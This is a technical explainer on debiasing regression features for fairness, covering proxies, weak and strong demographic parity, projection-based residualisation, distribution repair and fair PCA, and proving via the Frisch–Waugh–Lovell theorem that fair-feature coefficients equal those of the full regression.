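# Fairness and accuracy in regression on debiased features: what happens to the coefficients and the predictions

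## Protected attributes, proxies and the meaning of fairness in a regression

Regression is a statistical method for predicting an outcome, such as a salary or the repayment of a loan, from a weighted sum of other characteristics. Banks, insurers, employers and courts use such predictions to make decisions about people. In many of these decisions, the law forbids any dependence on race, sex or age, or the public objects to it. A characteristic that predictions should not depend on is called a protected attribute. United States law recognises race, sex, religion, disability status and place of birth, among others, according to the textbook chapter *Classification* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan.

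Debiasing the features is one way to make predictions depend less on the protected attribute. Before fitting the regression, the analyst subtracts from every feature the part that the protected attribute predicts. The resulting predictions also tend to fit the outcome less well. Whether the regression coefficients change depends on what they are compared with. Here, Y is the outcome, X the original features, S the protected attribute or attributes, and R the fair, or debiased, features.

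### What a coefficient says

A linear regression predicts the outcome as

Ŷ = b₀ + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + bₚXₚ

where b₀ is a constant, the intercept, and the other b's are the coefficients. The usual fitting method, least squares, picks the values that make the sum of the squared differences between actual and predicted outcomes as small as possible.

Suppose an analyst uses an employer's records to regress salary on workers' years of education, years of experience and origin (native or immigrant). The coefficient of education is then the difference in average salary associated with one more year of education, "holding all other regressors constant", in the words of the lecture notes *Interpreting Regressors*. Here, that means among workers with the same experience and origin.

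Statisticians have reservations about that phrase. Nobody holds anything constant in a set of personnel records, and *Terence's Stuff* (2012), a column published by the Institute of Mathematical Statistics, points out that the phrase can even be meaningless, for instance when one variable is the square of another. It recommends "adjusting for" instead, and describes a coefficient as how the outcome responds, on average, to change in one feature after allowing for simultaneous linear change in the others, in the data at hand. *Regressions are commonly misinterpreted* (2016) likewise objects that the "held constant" reading misdescribes how multiple regression works. The everyday phrase is good enough for the pay example as long as one remembers that it refers to a comparison within existing data, not to an experiment.

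A coefficient's value depends on which other variables are in the regression. According to IMS, when a second variable is added to a regression with one feature, the feature's coefficient stays the same only if the two are uncorrelated or the new variable's coefficient is zero. In the pay example, adding or removing origin will therefore change the coefficient of education whenever origin is correlated with education and has a nonzero coefficient when both are included.

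### How well a regression fits

The standard measure of error for a numerical outcome is the squared error, (Y − Ŷ)², averaged over everyone. Squaring makes one large miss count for more than several small ones. R² puts this average on a common scale:

R² = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of Y)

R² is zero if the predictions do no better than predicting the overall average for everyone, and one if they are exact. For a least-squares regression with an intercept, fitted and measured on the same data, it equals the variance of the predictions divided by the variance of the outcome, which is why R² is usually described as the share of variance that the model accounts for. A single figure for the whole population can hide a poor fit in one group. *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint* (Tierny, Charpentier and Hu, 2025) therefore also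 computes R² within each group and averages the results, weighted by group size.

When the outcome is yes or no (the borrower repays or defaults), the regression gives a score, and a cut-off turns the score into a predicted class. Classification accuracy is the share of cases in which the predicted class is right. It is easy to understand but coarse. In an example from *Classification*, a model that always predicts "no fatal accident" would have very high accuracy but be useless for judging risk.

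### Why leaving the attribute out is not enough

A prediction can still depend on a protected attribute such as origin after that column is deleted, because the remaining features may include proxies, which are features correlated with the protected attribute. Deleting the column is called fairness through unawareness. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (Charpentier, 2022) describes it as both very popular and a very bad idea.

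Suppose that an employer pays immigrants less than natives with the same education and experience, and that immigrants in the records have, on average, fewer years of education. *Fairness-aware machine learning* (2017) works through a similar case with education as the only other feature. When the origin column is deleted, only education can account for any of the immigrants' lower pay, so least squares gives it a larger coefficient than the employer's real reward for a year of schooling. Predicted pay then falls more steeply as education decreases, and because immigrants have less education on average, the model reproduces part of the underpayment through a feature that looks neutral. Tierny and colleagues call an attribute's influence direct when it acts through the attribute's own coefficient and indirect when it acts through correlated features. Deleting the origin column removes the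 direct influence and, in this example, strengthens the indirect influence.

A proxy can be much weaker than education is here and still matter, because proxies can be combined. Visits to Pinterest were slightly correlated with being female in the United States when *Classification* was written. That correlation was far too weak to identify anyone's sex, but a browsing history with many such correlations predicts it far better. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) therefore measure the strength of proxies jointly in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*. They train a classifier to guess the protected attribute from all the other features and record how well it separates the groups. In experiments on seven datasets, combinations of proxies and biased outcome records could contribute far more to discrimination than a shortage of training data on the disadvantaged group.

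In a linear regression, a proxy may consist of parts of several features' terms. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, search every partial version of the weighted sum, with each term kept, shrunk or dropped. They look for one that correlates strongly with the protected attribute and varies enough to have a large influence on the prediction. One full term plus half of another can be a stronger proxy than either term alone, and checking the features one at a time would miss it.

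Mervič (2023), in *Why Removing Features Isn't Enough*, fitted logistic regressions (the standard regression for yes-or-no outcomes) to the Adult dataset, a widely used set of census records on income. Accuracy and the gaps between groups were nearly the same whether the protected attribute was hidden or present, and a separate model could predict sex from the remaining features with high accuracy. The evidence is informal because Mervič compared the gaps by eye on plots, since the software needed the hidden attribute to compute fairness scores. Sex was also the second least important feature, so hiding it could hardly have changed much.

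The software's difficulty is general. Charpentier stresses that an organisation cannot measure or correct a disparity if it does not record the protected attribute. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) grants that unawareness reduces explicit bias but finds it generally insufficient because proxies remain.

One could also delete the proxies. American law has scrutinized proxies since 1971, when the Supreme Court ruled against the Duke Power Company for requiring a high-school diploma for promotion to jobs in which, as Yeom and colleagues recount, the diploma had little to do with competence. Most proxies are harder to dismiss, because deleting them also discards useful information. Education, for example, helps to predict pay even among workers of the same origin. *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) discusses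 disputes over postcodes and credit scores, and proposes a method that eliminates the proxy effects while preserving more accuracy than an outright ban on the contentious variables. Debiasing features is a similar compromise, in which the analyst keeps education and removes only the part that origin predicts.

### Weak and strong demographic parity

"Predictions should not depend on the attribute" can mean two things. Weak demographic parity requires the average prediction to be the same in every group:

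E[Ŷ | S = s] = E[Ŷ] for every group s

Strong demographic parity requires the whole distribution of predictions to be the same, so that the share of people below any given value y does not differ between groups:

P(Ŷ ≤ y | S = s) = P(Ŷ ≤ y) for every group s and every value y

Strong parity implies weak parity, but not the reverse. The unqualified term "demographic parity" is ambiguous. Yeom and colleagues use it for equal averages, which *Constrained Reweighting of Distributions* (2023) calls demographic parity in expectation, while *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) uses it for equal distributions.

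Weak parity has a close link with correlation. Let S be 1 for immigrants and 0 for natives, and let p be the share of immigrants. The covariance of prediction and attribute, which is the numerator of their correlation, works out as

Cov(Ŷ, S) = p(1 − p) × (E[Ŷ | S = 1] − E[Ŷ | S = 0])

With two groups, the correlation between the predictions and group membership is zero exactly when the two average predictions are equal. With more groups, the average predictions are all equal exactly when the predictions have zero correlation with each group's 0/1 membership column. For a numerical attribute such as age, zero correlation does not guarantee equal averages. Predictions that are high for the young and the old and low for the middle-aged can have zero correlation with age.

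Even with only two groups, predictions can be uncorrelated with group membership and still depend on it. Suppose every native worker gets the same middling prediction, while half of the immigrants get a low one and the other half a high one, with the same average in both groups. The correlation is zero and weak parity holds, yet anyone who sees a prediction can tell which group the worker belongs to. If the employer promotes everybody above a cut-off slightly higher than the middle prediction, half of the immigrants pass and no natives do. If the cut-off is slightly lower than the middle, all the natives pass, along with the same half of the immigrants. *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (2019) points out that parity at one cut-off does not guarantee parity at another; strong parity guarantees it at all of them.

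The predictions in this example are uncorrelated with the attribute but not independent of it, because correlation measures only linear association. Charpentier describes a stricter test, which finds the largest correlation obtainable by transforming both variables in any way. This maximum is zero only if the variables are independent. Here, squaring each prediction's distance from the overall average gives zero for every native and a positive number for every immigrant, so the transformed predictions are correlated with the attribute.

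The distinction matters because debiasing by subtraction removes correlations. *Learning Fair and Interpretable Representations via Linear Orthogonalization* (He, Burghardt and Lerman, 2019) constructs features that have zero correlation with the protected attributes, so the predictions of a linear regression on them also have zero correlation with those attributes. For groups, this guarantees weak parity but not, in general, strong parity.

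Other fairness criteria take into account the actual outcome, which demographic parity ignores. Equal error rates require a lender to wrongly reject the same share of people who would repay in each group, and to wrongly approve the same share of those who would default. Calibration within groups requires that a score of, say, 70% correspond to a 70% repayment rate in each group. Debiased features aim at demographic parity, and this choice is open to dispute. Charpentier observes that even a perfect predictor violates parity when outcomes differ between groups. Parity also doesn't rule out careless treatment. *Classification* gives the example of a company that hires at equal rates from two groups but screens applicants diligently in only one of them.

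### Three regressions, two sets of "original" coefficients

The effect of debiasing shows up in a comparison of three regressions of the same outcome.

| Name | Features in the equation | Pay example |
|---|---|---|
| Full regression | X and S | education, experience and origin |
| Attribute-blind regression | X only | education and experience |
| Fair-feature regression | R only | education and experience, each without the part that origin predicts |

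*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) reports a similar three-way comparison by Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, who predicted the college grades of American students with race-aware, race-blind and "race-orthogonalized" algorithms. They ranked white and Black applicants separately and filled a hypothetical class from the top of each list. For any given academic level of the class, the race-aware predictions allowed the largest share of Black students. That result assumes the college may openly use race in admissions, which differs from requiring the predictions themselves to satisfy parity. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) takes the fair-feature approach, regressing the predictors on the protected attribute and keeping the residuals, and analyses how much R² falls.

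A common question about fair features is whether their coefficients match "the original coefficients", which can mean those of the full regression or those of the attribute-blind one. These two usually differ, as they did for education in the pay example. He et al. prove that, in linear regression with complete debiasing, the fair-feature coefficients equal those of the full regression, so they generally differ from the attribute-blind ones. A social scientist who has controlled for origin will therefore find the coefficient of education unchanged after switching to fair features, while an employer whose existing model leaves origin out will usually see it change.

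## How a feature is made fair

To make a fair version of a feature, the analyst regresses the feature on the protected attribute and keeps the residual, which is the actual value minus the predicted one. With two groups, each person's predicted value is their group's average. If native workers average 14 years of education and immigrants 12, a native with 15 years and an immigrant with 13 both get a fair value of +1, because each is one year above their group's average.

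He et al. describe the operation geometrically, which makes it easier to see how it handles several protected attributes at once. Their account later appeared in conference proceedings as *A geometric solution to fair representations* (2020).

### The projection, step by step

Each column of the data is a list of n numbers, one per person, and one can picture it as an arrow in a space with n dimensions. The analyst begins by centring the data, which means subtracting from every column, protected or not, its own average. The correlation between two centred columns is the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

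corr(X, S) = (X · S) / (‖X‖ ‖S‖)

Here X · S is the sum of the products of the two columns' corresponding entries, and ‖X‖ is the length of X's arrow, √(X · X). Two columns have zero correlation exactly when their arrows are at right angles. So a fair feature must be at right angles to every protected column, and should otherwise stay as close to the original feature as possible.

The next step replaces the protected columns with an orthonormal basis, a set of arrows that have length one, are at right angles to one another and together carry the same information. The Gram–Schmidt process builds this basis one column at a time. It scales the first protected column to length one, then subtracts from the second column the part that lies along the first, and scales what is left:

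p₁ = S₁ / ‖S₁‖

p₂ = (S₂ − (p₁ · S₂)p₁) / ‖S₂ − (p₁ · S₂)p₁‖

Any further columns follow in the same way. Finally, the analyst subtracts from each feature the part that lies along each basis arrow:

R = X − (p₁ · X)p₁ − (p₂ · X)p₂ − … = (I − P)X

The identity matrix I leaves a column unchanged. The projection matrix P = p₁p₁ᵀ + p₂p₂ᵀ + … extracts the part of a column that the protected attributes predict linearly.

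The basis matters when protected attributes are correlated. Suppose an analyst skips it and removes from education first the part that origin predicts and then, in a separate regression, the part that age predicts. The second step subtracts a multiple of the age column, so if age is correlated with origin, it brings back some of the correlation with origin that the first step removed. Gram–Schmidt avoids this because p₂ contains only the part of age that origin does not predict.

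Regressing the feature on all the protected columns together by ordinary least squares gives the same residuals, and Fairlearn, an open-source library of fairness tools, computes them this way. Its user guide, *Preprocessing*, shows the result on hospital records of diabetes patients. The correlations between a race column and three features, including length of stay and Medicare coverage, drop to zero, while the features remain correlated with one another.

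Every weighted sum of fair features also has zero correlation with S, because adding vectors at right angles to S gives another vector at right angles to S. A model that only adds up these features therefore cannot combine many weak proxies into a strong one.

The calculation is fast. The full matrix P would have about two billion entries for the 45,222 people in the Adult data, but the calculation doesn't require writing it out, because each term (p₁ · X)p₁ takes only a sum of products and a multiplication. The time grows in proportion to the number of people and the number of features, and at most with the square of the number of protected columns. He and colleagues report less than 200 milliseconds for Adult, with 103 features and one protected attribute, age.

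### Categories, combinations and curves

A protected attribute with m categories becomes m − 1 columns of zeros and ones, called dummy variables. The last category needs no column, because anyone with a zero in every column belongs to it. After the subtraction, each fair feature has the same average in every category.

If there are several attributes, each adds its own set of columns. With one column for origin and another for sex, the method equalises averages between natives and immigrants and between men and women, but not necessarily among the four combinations. Suppose the four combinations are equally large, and a fair feature averages +1 for native men and immigrant women and −1 for native women and immigrant men. It averages zero for each origin and each sex, so it meets the method's condition. Equalising the averages in all four groups requires another column for the combination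 of origin and sex, and the number of such columns grows quickly with the number of attributes.

A numerical attribute such as age needs only one column, but that column removes only a straight-line relationship. To remove curved relationships too, the analyst can add age squared or a set of age bands as further protected columns. He et al. leave the general removal of non-linear relationships to future work.

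### How close the fair feature stays to the original

The projection splits a centred feature into two parts at right angles, X = PX + R. By Pythagoras' theorem,

‖X‖² = ‖PX‖² + ‖R‖²

The ratio ‖PX‖² / ‖X‖² is the R² of the regression of the feature on S, that is, the share of the feature's variance that the protected attributes account for. (The R in R² has nothing to do with the fair feature R.) Because R is at right angles to PX, the product R · X equals R · R, or ‖R‖². The correlation between the fair feature and the original is therefore

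corr(R, X) = ‖R‖² / (‖R‖ ‖X‖) = ‖R‖ / ‖X‖ = √(1 − R²)

The correlation between a debiased feature and its original is the square root of the share of variance that remains, so it stays high even after a large loss. A feature that loses 10% of its variance still has a correlation of 0.95 with its original, and one that loses half has a correlation of 0.71.

He and colleagues report average correlations between the original and debiased features of 0.993 for the German credit data (1,000 people, with sex as the protected attribute) and 0.994 for both Adult and COMPAS, a set of records on 6,172 criminal defendants, with race as the protected attribute. They take this as evidence that the fair features are almost as interpretable as the originals. Debiasing changes most features in these datasets very little, because the typical feature shares only about 1.4% of its variance with the protected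 attribute when the correlation is 0.993 (R² = 1 − 0.993² = 0.014), and about 1.2% when it is 0.994.

A high average can hide a few strong proxies, though. With 103 features, an average of 0.994 is compatible with 102 features that do not change at all and one whose correlation with its original is only 0.38, which would have lost about 85% of its variance. This is an arithmetical extreme, not a finding about Adult. But a high average is easy to reach in Adult, because it has only 14 attributes before the analyst splits categories such as occupation into separate columns, and many columns for rare categories can have little correlation with anything. In COMPAS, which has nine features, the same average means that no single feature can have lost more than about 10% of its variance. The correlation of each feature with its original is more informative than the average, particularly for features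 with large coefficients.

### What new cases require

The matrix P belongs to the people in the training data and cannot handle a new applicant. The analyst instead keeps the averages and the regression coefficients from training and applies them to the new person:

R_new = X_new − X̄ − b(S_new − S̄)

X̄ and S̄ are the training averages, and b is the coefficient from the regression of the feature on S. If there are several protected columns, each has its own such term. Fairlearn's version does not subtract X̄, which keeps education on its usual scale of years and changes only the intercept of the later regression.

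The formula includes S_new, so the method needs the protected attribute of every person it makes a prediction about. In the example above, a worker with 13 years of education has a fair value of +1 if an immigrant and −1 if a native, so the employer must know the worker's origin to choose the right value. Fairlearn requires the sensitive columns again when it transforms new data, and drops them only afterwards. The final regression has no coefficient for origin, but the procedure as a whole uses origin, which some laws may forbid.

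The correlation is exactly zero only in the training data. If immigrants' average education later rises from 12 years to 13 while natives' stays the same, immigrants' fair values will average +1 and natives' will still average zero. Re-estimating the amount to subtract for each new batch of applicants would restore the zero correlation, but a person's fair value would then depend on who else had applied, and the amount could not be estimated from a single applicant.

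The analyst also has to decide which differences between groups to subtract. Bower, Niss and colleagues (2018), in *Debiasing representations by removing unwanted variation due to protected attributes*, remove less than the full difference. They estimate the effect of race on the features only among people whom a fair algorithm should treat alike, and subtract that. With the COMPAS data, they put defendants who did not reoffend within two years in one group and sorted the others by the seriousness of the new charge. This is meant to remove the correlation with race among people with the same legitimate characteristics, so racial differences in those characteristics can remain. When they classed the upper half of risk scores as risky, debiasing changed the share of non-reoffenders wrongly classed as risky from 22% to 42% for white defendants and from 40% to 27% for Black defendants. The gap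 shrank only slightly and changed direction, which shows that removing correlations from features does not by itself equalise errors.

### Why ridge regression leaves a trace of the attribute

Only ordinary least squares guarantees residuals that are uncorrelated with S. Komiyama and colleagues (2018), in *Nonconvex Optimization for Regression with Fairness Constraints*, build on the same residuals. They regress the outcome on the fair features and S together, and let the user cap the share of the predictions' variance that comes from S. Scutari, Panero and Proissl (2021), in *Achieving Fairness with a Simple Ridge Penalty*, found that Komiyama and colleagues had computed the residuals in their experiments by ridge regression, which can leave them correlated with S.

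Ridge regression adds a penalty to the squared error, equal to a number c times the sum of the squared coefficients, and so pulls the coefficients towards zero. This often improves predictions, but here it means that the analyst subtracts too little. With one protected column, the ridge coefficient is (S · X) / (S · S + c), and the product of S with the residual comes to

S · R = (S · X) × c / (S · S + c)

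With c = 0, this is ordinary least squares, and no covariance remains between the feature and the attribute. If S · S is 900 and c is 100, a tenth of the original covariance remains. As c grows, the remaining covariance approaches the original.

Scutari and colleagues measured the consequences in a constructed example with three features and three protected attributes, all weakly correlated. They chose the penalties by cross-validation, which compares settings by their performance on held-out data. They computed the share of variance due to S twice, once allowing for the leftover covariance and once ignoring it. The two figures differed by 3% to 5% when the cap was 1% or 2%, and by up to 16% when the cap was 10%. These are relative errors, so a 16% error in a 10% share is only about 1.6 percentage points. They expect a larger bias where the variables are more strongly correlated.

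Nearly identical protected columns make least-squares coefficients unstable, which can be a good reason to use ridge regression. Scutari and colleagues suggest summarising S by a smaller number of uncorrelated combinations instead. If a protected column is exactly redundant, Gram–Schmidt reduces it to zero and the analyst can drop it. In either case, the analyst can check that the correlations between the finished features and S are zero apart from rounding.

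### Matching whole distributions

Subtraction gives every group the same average but leaves other differences in place. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, instead give each feature the same distribution in every group. They find a person's rank within his or her group, look up the value at that rank in each group, and assign the person the median of those values.

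The illustration uses invented scores on the SAT, an American college admission test. Women average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. The common distribution has an average of 475 and a standard deviation of 75. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so both receive 625. Only subtracting each group's average would give the woman +200 and the man +100. The averages would be equal, but the women's scores would still be twice as spread out, and nearly everyone above +150 would be a woman.

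Repairing a feature preserves the order of people within each group, and a repaired SAT score is still recognisably an SAT score. But repair equalises the distribution of each feature separately, so weighted sums of features can still be distributed differently between groups. If education and experience rise together among natives but move in opposite directions among immigrants, their sum varies more among natives, even when each feature has the same distribution in both groups. The average of the sum is the same in both groups, so a linear regression on the repaired features satisfies weak parity, but not necessarily strong parity.

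Johndrow and Lum (2017), in *An algorithm for removing sensitive information*, demonstrate this with a simulation of 10,000 people in two groups, where the second feature depends more strongly on the first in one group than in the other. After they repaired each feature separately, the predictions for one group still had a much longer right tail. They solve the problem by adjusting the features in a chain, the first for S, the second for S and the adjusted first feature, and so on. If the models behind these adjustments are right, the adjusted features together are independent of S, and so is any prediction from them. In the simulation, the two groups' predictions became nearly identical.

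Chaining makes the features harder to interpret. When Johndrow and Lum adjust only for race, the number of prior arrests becomes a race-adjusted number of prior arrests. In the chain, it becomes the part that race and the previously adjusted features can't predict, so its meaning depends on the order of the features.

Features with few values cause a different difficulty, because ranks cannot separate people who share a value. Feldman and colleagues' repair therefore leaves a yes-or-no feature essentially as it was. Johndrow and Lum break the ties at random. If two groups are the same size and 60% of the first and 40% of the second have a one, a sixth of the ones in the first group become zeros and a sixth of the zeros in the second become ones. Two people with identical records can then receive different values. Subtracting each group's average involves no chance, but it turns a one into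 0.4 in the first group and 0.6 in the second. The groups then have the same average, but anyone who knows the two shares can tell a person's group from the value.

Distribution matching also needs more data. Feldman and colleagues divide each group into as many ranks as the smallest group has members, and handle several protected attributes by treating every combination as a group. Ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024 groups, whereas the projection needs only ten coefficients per feature. This is a critical disadvantage of Johndrow and Lum's method according to He and colleagues, but the comparison is somewhat unfair. The ten-column projection does not equalise even the averages across the 1,024 groups. Johndrow and Lum use regression models precisely so that estimates for small groups can use data from large ones, so their method depends instead on how good those models are. With enough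 data, a few combinations need not be a problem. On the Adult dataset, Feldman and colleagues found that repairing for sex and race jointly reduced accuracy about as much as repairing for whichever of the two reduced it more on its own.

Like subtraction, all of these repairs require each new person's protected attribute, because a person's rank within their group can't be determined without knowing the group.

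### Fair principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces a set of features with a smaller number of weighted sums, called components, that preserve as much of the variance as possible. *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning* (Kleindessner et al., 2023) adds the condition that every component must have the same average in every group. With two groups, this rules out the direction in feature space that runs from one group's average to the other's. The method finds the best components at right angles to that direction, using the same kind of calculation as ordinary PCA and taking about as long.

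Like subtraction, fair PCA guarantees zero correlation between S and any weighted sum of the components. The components are fully independent of S if the features follow a normal distribution in each group, with the same variances and correlations. Otherwise a non-linear model may still detect a difference between the groups. Kleindessner and colleagues tested fair PCA on the Adult dataset with ten components. With a linear classifier, the gap between the groups' rates of positive predictions fell from 0.18 with ordinary PCA to 0.04 with fair PCA, but with a non-linear classifier it stayed at 0.16. A variant that also tries to equalise the groups' variances and correlations can reduce such gaps, but an exact solution does not always exist.

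Fair PCA needs the protected attribute only in training. The weights are the same for everyone and apply only to the original features, so an employer can compute a new applicant's components without knowing the applicant's origin. Bower and colleagues analyse a similar operation, known from work on word embeddings, for data where the attribute wasn't recorded.

The drawback is that the method discards everything along the forbidden direction, including differences between people in the same group. If education is the only feature, nothing is left, whereas subtracting the group average preserves each worker's distance from it. Each attribute removes one direction fewer than its number of groups, and these losses add up across attributes. With d features and a single attribute with m groups, at most d − m + 1 components remain, so nine features and six racial categories leave no more than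 four.

He and colleagues object that components are harder to interpret than the original features, since each may mix education, experience and all the other features. In a linear regression, one can multiply out the weights to recover a coefficient for each original feature, but together these coefficients have to cancel the difference between the group averages. The coefficient of education then depends partly on what is needed to offset experience, and not only on how pay varies with education.

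## Linear regression: which coefficients stay the same

The fair-feature coefficients exactly equal those of the full regression in any dataset, however strongly the features depend on the protected attribute.

### A worked example

Let S be +1 for natives and −1 for immigrants, with equally many of each. Let X be education, measured in standard deviations from the overall average, and let Y be pay, measured from its overall average in some convenient unit. Suppose that

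X = 0.6S + U

Y = 2X + S + noise

U is the part of education unrelated to origin, with variance 0.64. The noise has variance 1 and is unrelated to S and U. Natives therefore average 0.6 on education and immigrants −0.6, and the variance of X is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. One more unit of education adds 2 to pay. At the same level of education, natives earn 2 more than immigrants, because S is +1 for natives and −1 for immigrants.

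The fair feature is R = X − 0.6S, which equals U. In a regression with one feature, the least-squares coefficient is the covariance of the feature and the outcome divided by the feature's variance. This is 2.6 / 1 = 2.6 for X and 1.28 / 0.64 = 2 for R.

| Regression | Fitted equation | Coefficient of education |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Ŷ = 2X + S | 2 |
| Attribute-blind | Ŷ = 2.6X | 2.6 |
| Fair-feature | Ŷ = 2R | 2 |

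The attribute-blind regression's coefficient of 2.6 is a weighted average of two slopes. Within each group, pay rises by 2 per unit of education. Between the groups, average pay rises from −2.2 to 2.2 while average education rises from −0.6 to 0.6, a slope of 3.67. The weights are the shares of education's variance within the groups (64%) and between them (36%), so the coefficient is 0.64 × 2 + 0.36 × 3.67 = 2.6. Subtracting each group's average education removes the differences between the groups, so only the slope of 2 remains.

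### Why the coefficients are equal

Coefficients are the least-squares coefficients exactly when their residuals are at right angles to every feature in the regression. The proof uses only this fact and is written here for one feature and one protected attribute, with centred columns.

1. The full regression splits pay into Y = bX + gS + e, where the residual e is at right angles to X and S.
2. Debiasing splits education into X = dS + R, where R is at right angles to S.
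3. Putting the second equation into the first gives Y = bR + (g + bd)S + e.
4. Everything after bR is at right angles to R. This is true of S by construction, and of e because R is a combination of X and S.

So b is also the least-squares coefficient in a regression of Y on R alone. In the example, b = 2, g = 1 and d = 0.6, so the regression on R leaves a residual of 2.2S plus the noise. With several features and protected attributes, the same steps work with weighted sums in place of single terms. This requires only that the protected attributes do not perfectly predict any feature or combination of features, since debiasing would then leave no variation in it from which to estimate a coefficient.

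He and colleagues reach the same result through the normal equations, the simultaneous equations that determine least-squares coefficients. In the example, the full regression has two of them, built from variances and covariances:

1 × b + 0.6 × g = 2.6

0.6 × b + 1 × g = 2.2

Subtracting 0.6 times the second equation from the first eliminates g and leaves 0.64 × b = 1.28. This is the normal equation of the fair-feature regression, because 0.64 is the variance of R and 1.28 is its covariance with Y. The general proof does the same with matrices, subtracting multiples of the protected attributes' rows from the features' rows until the features' equations contain no protected attribute.

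### A theorem from 1907

The result is a case of the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, which comes from papers by Frisch and Waugh (1933) and Lovell (1963). In Frisch and Waugh's paper, the variable to remove was time. Taking the linear trend out of every series before the regression gives the same coefficients as including time as a regressor.

The statistician Udny Yule had already proved the theorem in 1907, and *The Yule-Frisch-Waugh-Lovell Theorem* (Basu, 2023) proposes adding his name to it. *George Udny Yule and the Interpretation of Regression Betas* (Corielli, 2025) describes how Yule came to it. In 1899 Yule was studying whether poverty in England rose where more of the poor received relief outside the workhouse. A simple association could reflect the relief itself or economic changes that affected both, so he added other variables to the regression and described the coefficient of relief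 as its effect with the others "kept constant". Eight years later he made that phrase exact by proving that a feature's coefficient in a regression with many variables equals its coefficient in a regression with that feature alone, after removing the other variables' linear contribution from both the outcome and the feature. According to Corielli, later authors got the credit because Yule's 1911 textbook became so familiar that people used its results without citing it.

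Yule wrote that his theorem held "without any reference to the form of the frequency distribution". The variables need not be normally distributed, and pay need not be a linear function of education. Ding (2024), in *Linear Model and Extensions*, calls the theorem purely algebraic, so the equality holds exactly in every sample, including small or irregular ones.

Fair-feature regression differs from Yule's version only in leaving the outcome unchanged, which does not affect the coefficients. The part of pay that origin predicts is a multiple of S, which is uncorrelated with R, so removing it from Y does not change the covariance of R and Y. Ding notes that debiasing the outcome is not crucial, unlike debiasing the feature.

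Debiasing only the features does affect the standard errors, which estimate how much a coefficient would vary from one sample to another. Software computes them from the residuals, and the residuals of the fair-feature regression still contain the pay gap between the groups. Their variance in the example is 2.2² + 1 = 5.84, compared with 1 in the full regression. With 1,000 people, the software would report a standard error of about 0.096 for the coefficient, compared with 0.040 in the full regression. Ding (2020), in *The Frisch-Waugh-Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors*, shows that debiasing the outcome as well makes the two standard errors agree, apart from a small correction for the number of coefficients. The larger standard error can make a real association look like chance, so an analyst testing whether education matters should debias the outcome too or use the standard error from the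 full regression.

### Why the attribute-blind coefficients differ

A similar substitution gives the attribute-blind coefficient. This time the analyst regresses the attribute on the feature, S = aX + V, where V is at right angles to X. Putting this into the full regression gives

Y = (b + ga)X + gV + e

The last two terms are at right angles to X, so the attribute-blind coefficient is b + ga. This is Cochran's formula, and econometricians call the extra term ga omitted-variable bias. In the example, a = 0.6 and g = 1, so the coefficient is 2 + 0.6 = 2.6. Here a is the slope for predicting origin from education, whereas debiasing uses d, the slope for predicting education from origin. Both are 0.6 in the example only because X and S have the same variance.

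The extra term can reverse a coefficient's sign, which is an instance of Simpson's paradox. Suppose natives earned 10 less than immigrants with the same education, so g = −5. The attribute-blind coefficient would be 2 − 3 = −1, and education would seem to lower pay even though it raises pay by 2 per unit in both groups. The fair-feature coefficient would still be 2.

With several features, a regression of S on all of them together gives each feature its own a. So a feature's coefficient can change even if the feature is uncorrelated with origin. Suppose education has a correlation of 0.6 with origin and 0.5 with experience, experience is uncorrelated with origin, and every column has variance 1. The regression of S on both features gives education an a of 0.8 and experience an a of −0.4. Debiasing leaves the experience column unchanged, because origin predicts none of it. But if g is 1, the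 coefficient of experience is 0.4 higher in the fair-feature regression than in the attribute-blind one.

The extra term is small if either of its factors is small. A small g means that origin adds little to the prediction of pay once the features are known. A small a means that the feature has little relation to origin once the other features are known. These numbers depend on units, so Ding also gives a version, due to Cinelli and Hazlett, that uses shares of variance:

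(difference between the coefficients)² = A × B / (1 − B) × V_Y / V_X

V_Y is the variance of pay that the features do not account for, and A is the share of V_Y that S accounts for. V_X is the variance of education that the other features do not account for, and B is the share of V_X that S accounts for. In the example, the squared difference is 0.39 × 0.36 / 0.64 × 1.64 / 1 = 0.36, so the difference is 0.6. If A and B were both 1% and the two variances stayed the same, the difference would be only 0.013.

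He and colleagues give a looser argument that fair features should be easy to interpret. Fair features closely approximate the originals, they reason, so the coefficients should be approximately the same too. But the equality with the full regression is exact even if a feature loses most of its variance, so it doesn't depend on closeness. Closeness also doesn't ensure that the coefficients are similar to the attribute-blind ones. Suppose the correlation between education and origin is only 0.1 but g is 10. The fair feature then has a correlation of 0.995 with the original, about as high as the averages in their datasets. Its coefficient is still 2, while the attribute-blind coefficient is 2 + 10 × 0.1 = 3.

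### What breaks the equality

**Penalties.** Like ridge regression, the lasso adds a penalty to the squared error, but the penalty is a multiple of the sum of the coefficients' absolute values rather than of their squares. This can set some coefficients to exactly zero, and *Fractional Ridge Regression* (2025) notes that it also biases large ones. Either penalty shrinks the coefficients of the full and fair-feature regressions by different amounts. With 1,000 people in the worked example:

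| Method | Size of the multiple | Full regression | Fair-feature regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Ridge | 160 | 1.72 | 1.6 |
| Lasso | 640 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Lasso | 2,560 | 1.2 | 0 |

In the last row, an analyst who uses the lasso to select features would keep education in one regression and drop it from the other.

The difference arises because the full regression also penalises the coefficient of S. Without that penalty, both regressions give the same b again, for ridge and lasso alike. For any b, regressing Y − bX on S without a penalty leaves the debiased outcome minus bR as the residual, so both regressions choose b to minimise the same quantity.

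**Rescaling.** Analysts usually scale features to variance 1 before ridge regression so that the penalty does not depend on the original units, as *Least angle and ℓ₁ penalized regression* (2008) explains. Scaling them after debiasing changes the coefficients. The fair feature in the example has a standard deviation of 0.8, so dividing it by 0.8 multiplies its coefficient by 0.8, from 2 to 1.6. In their proof, He and colleagues scale the features to a standard deviation of 1 before debiasing and do not rescale them afterwards.

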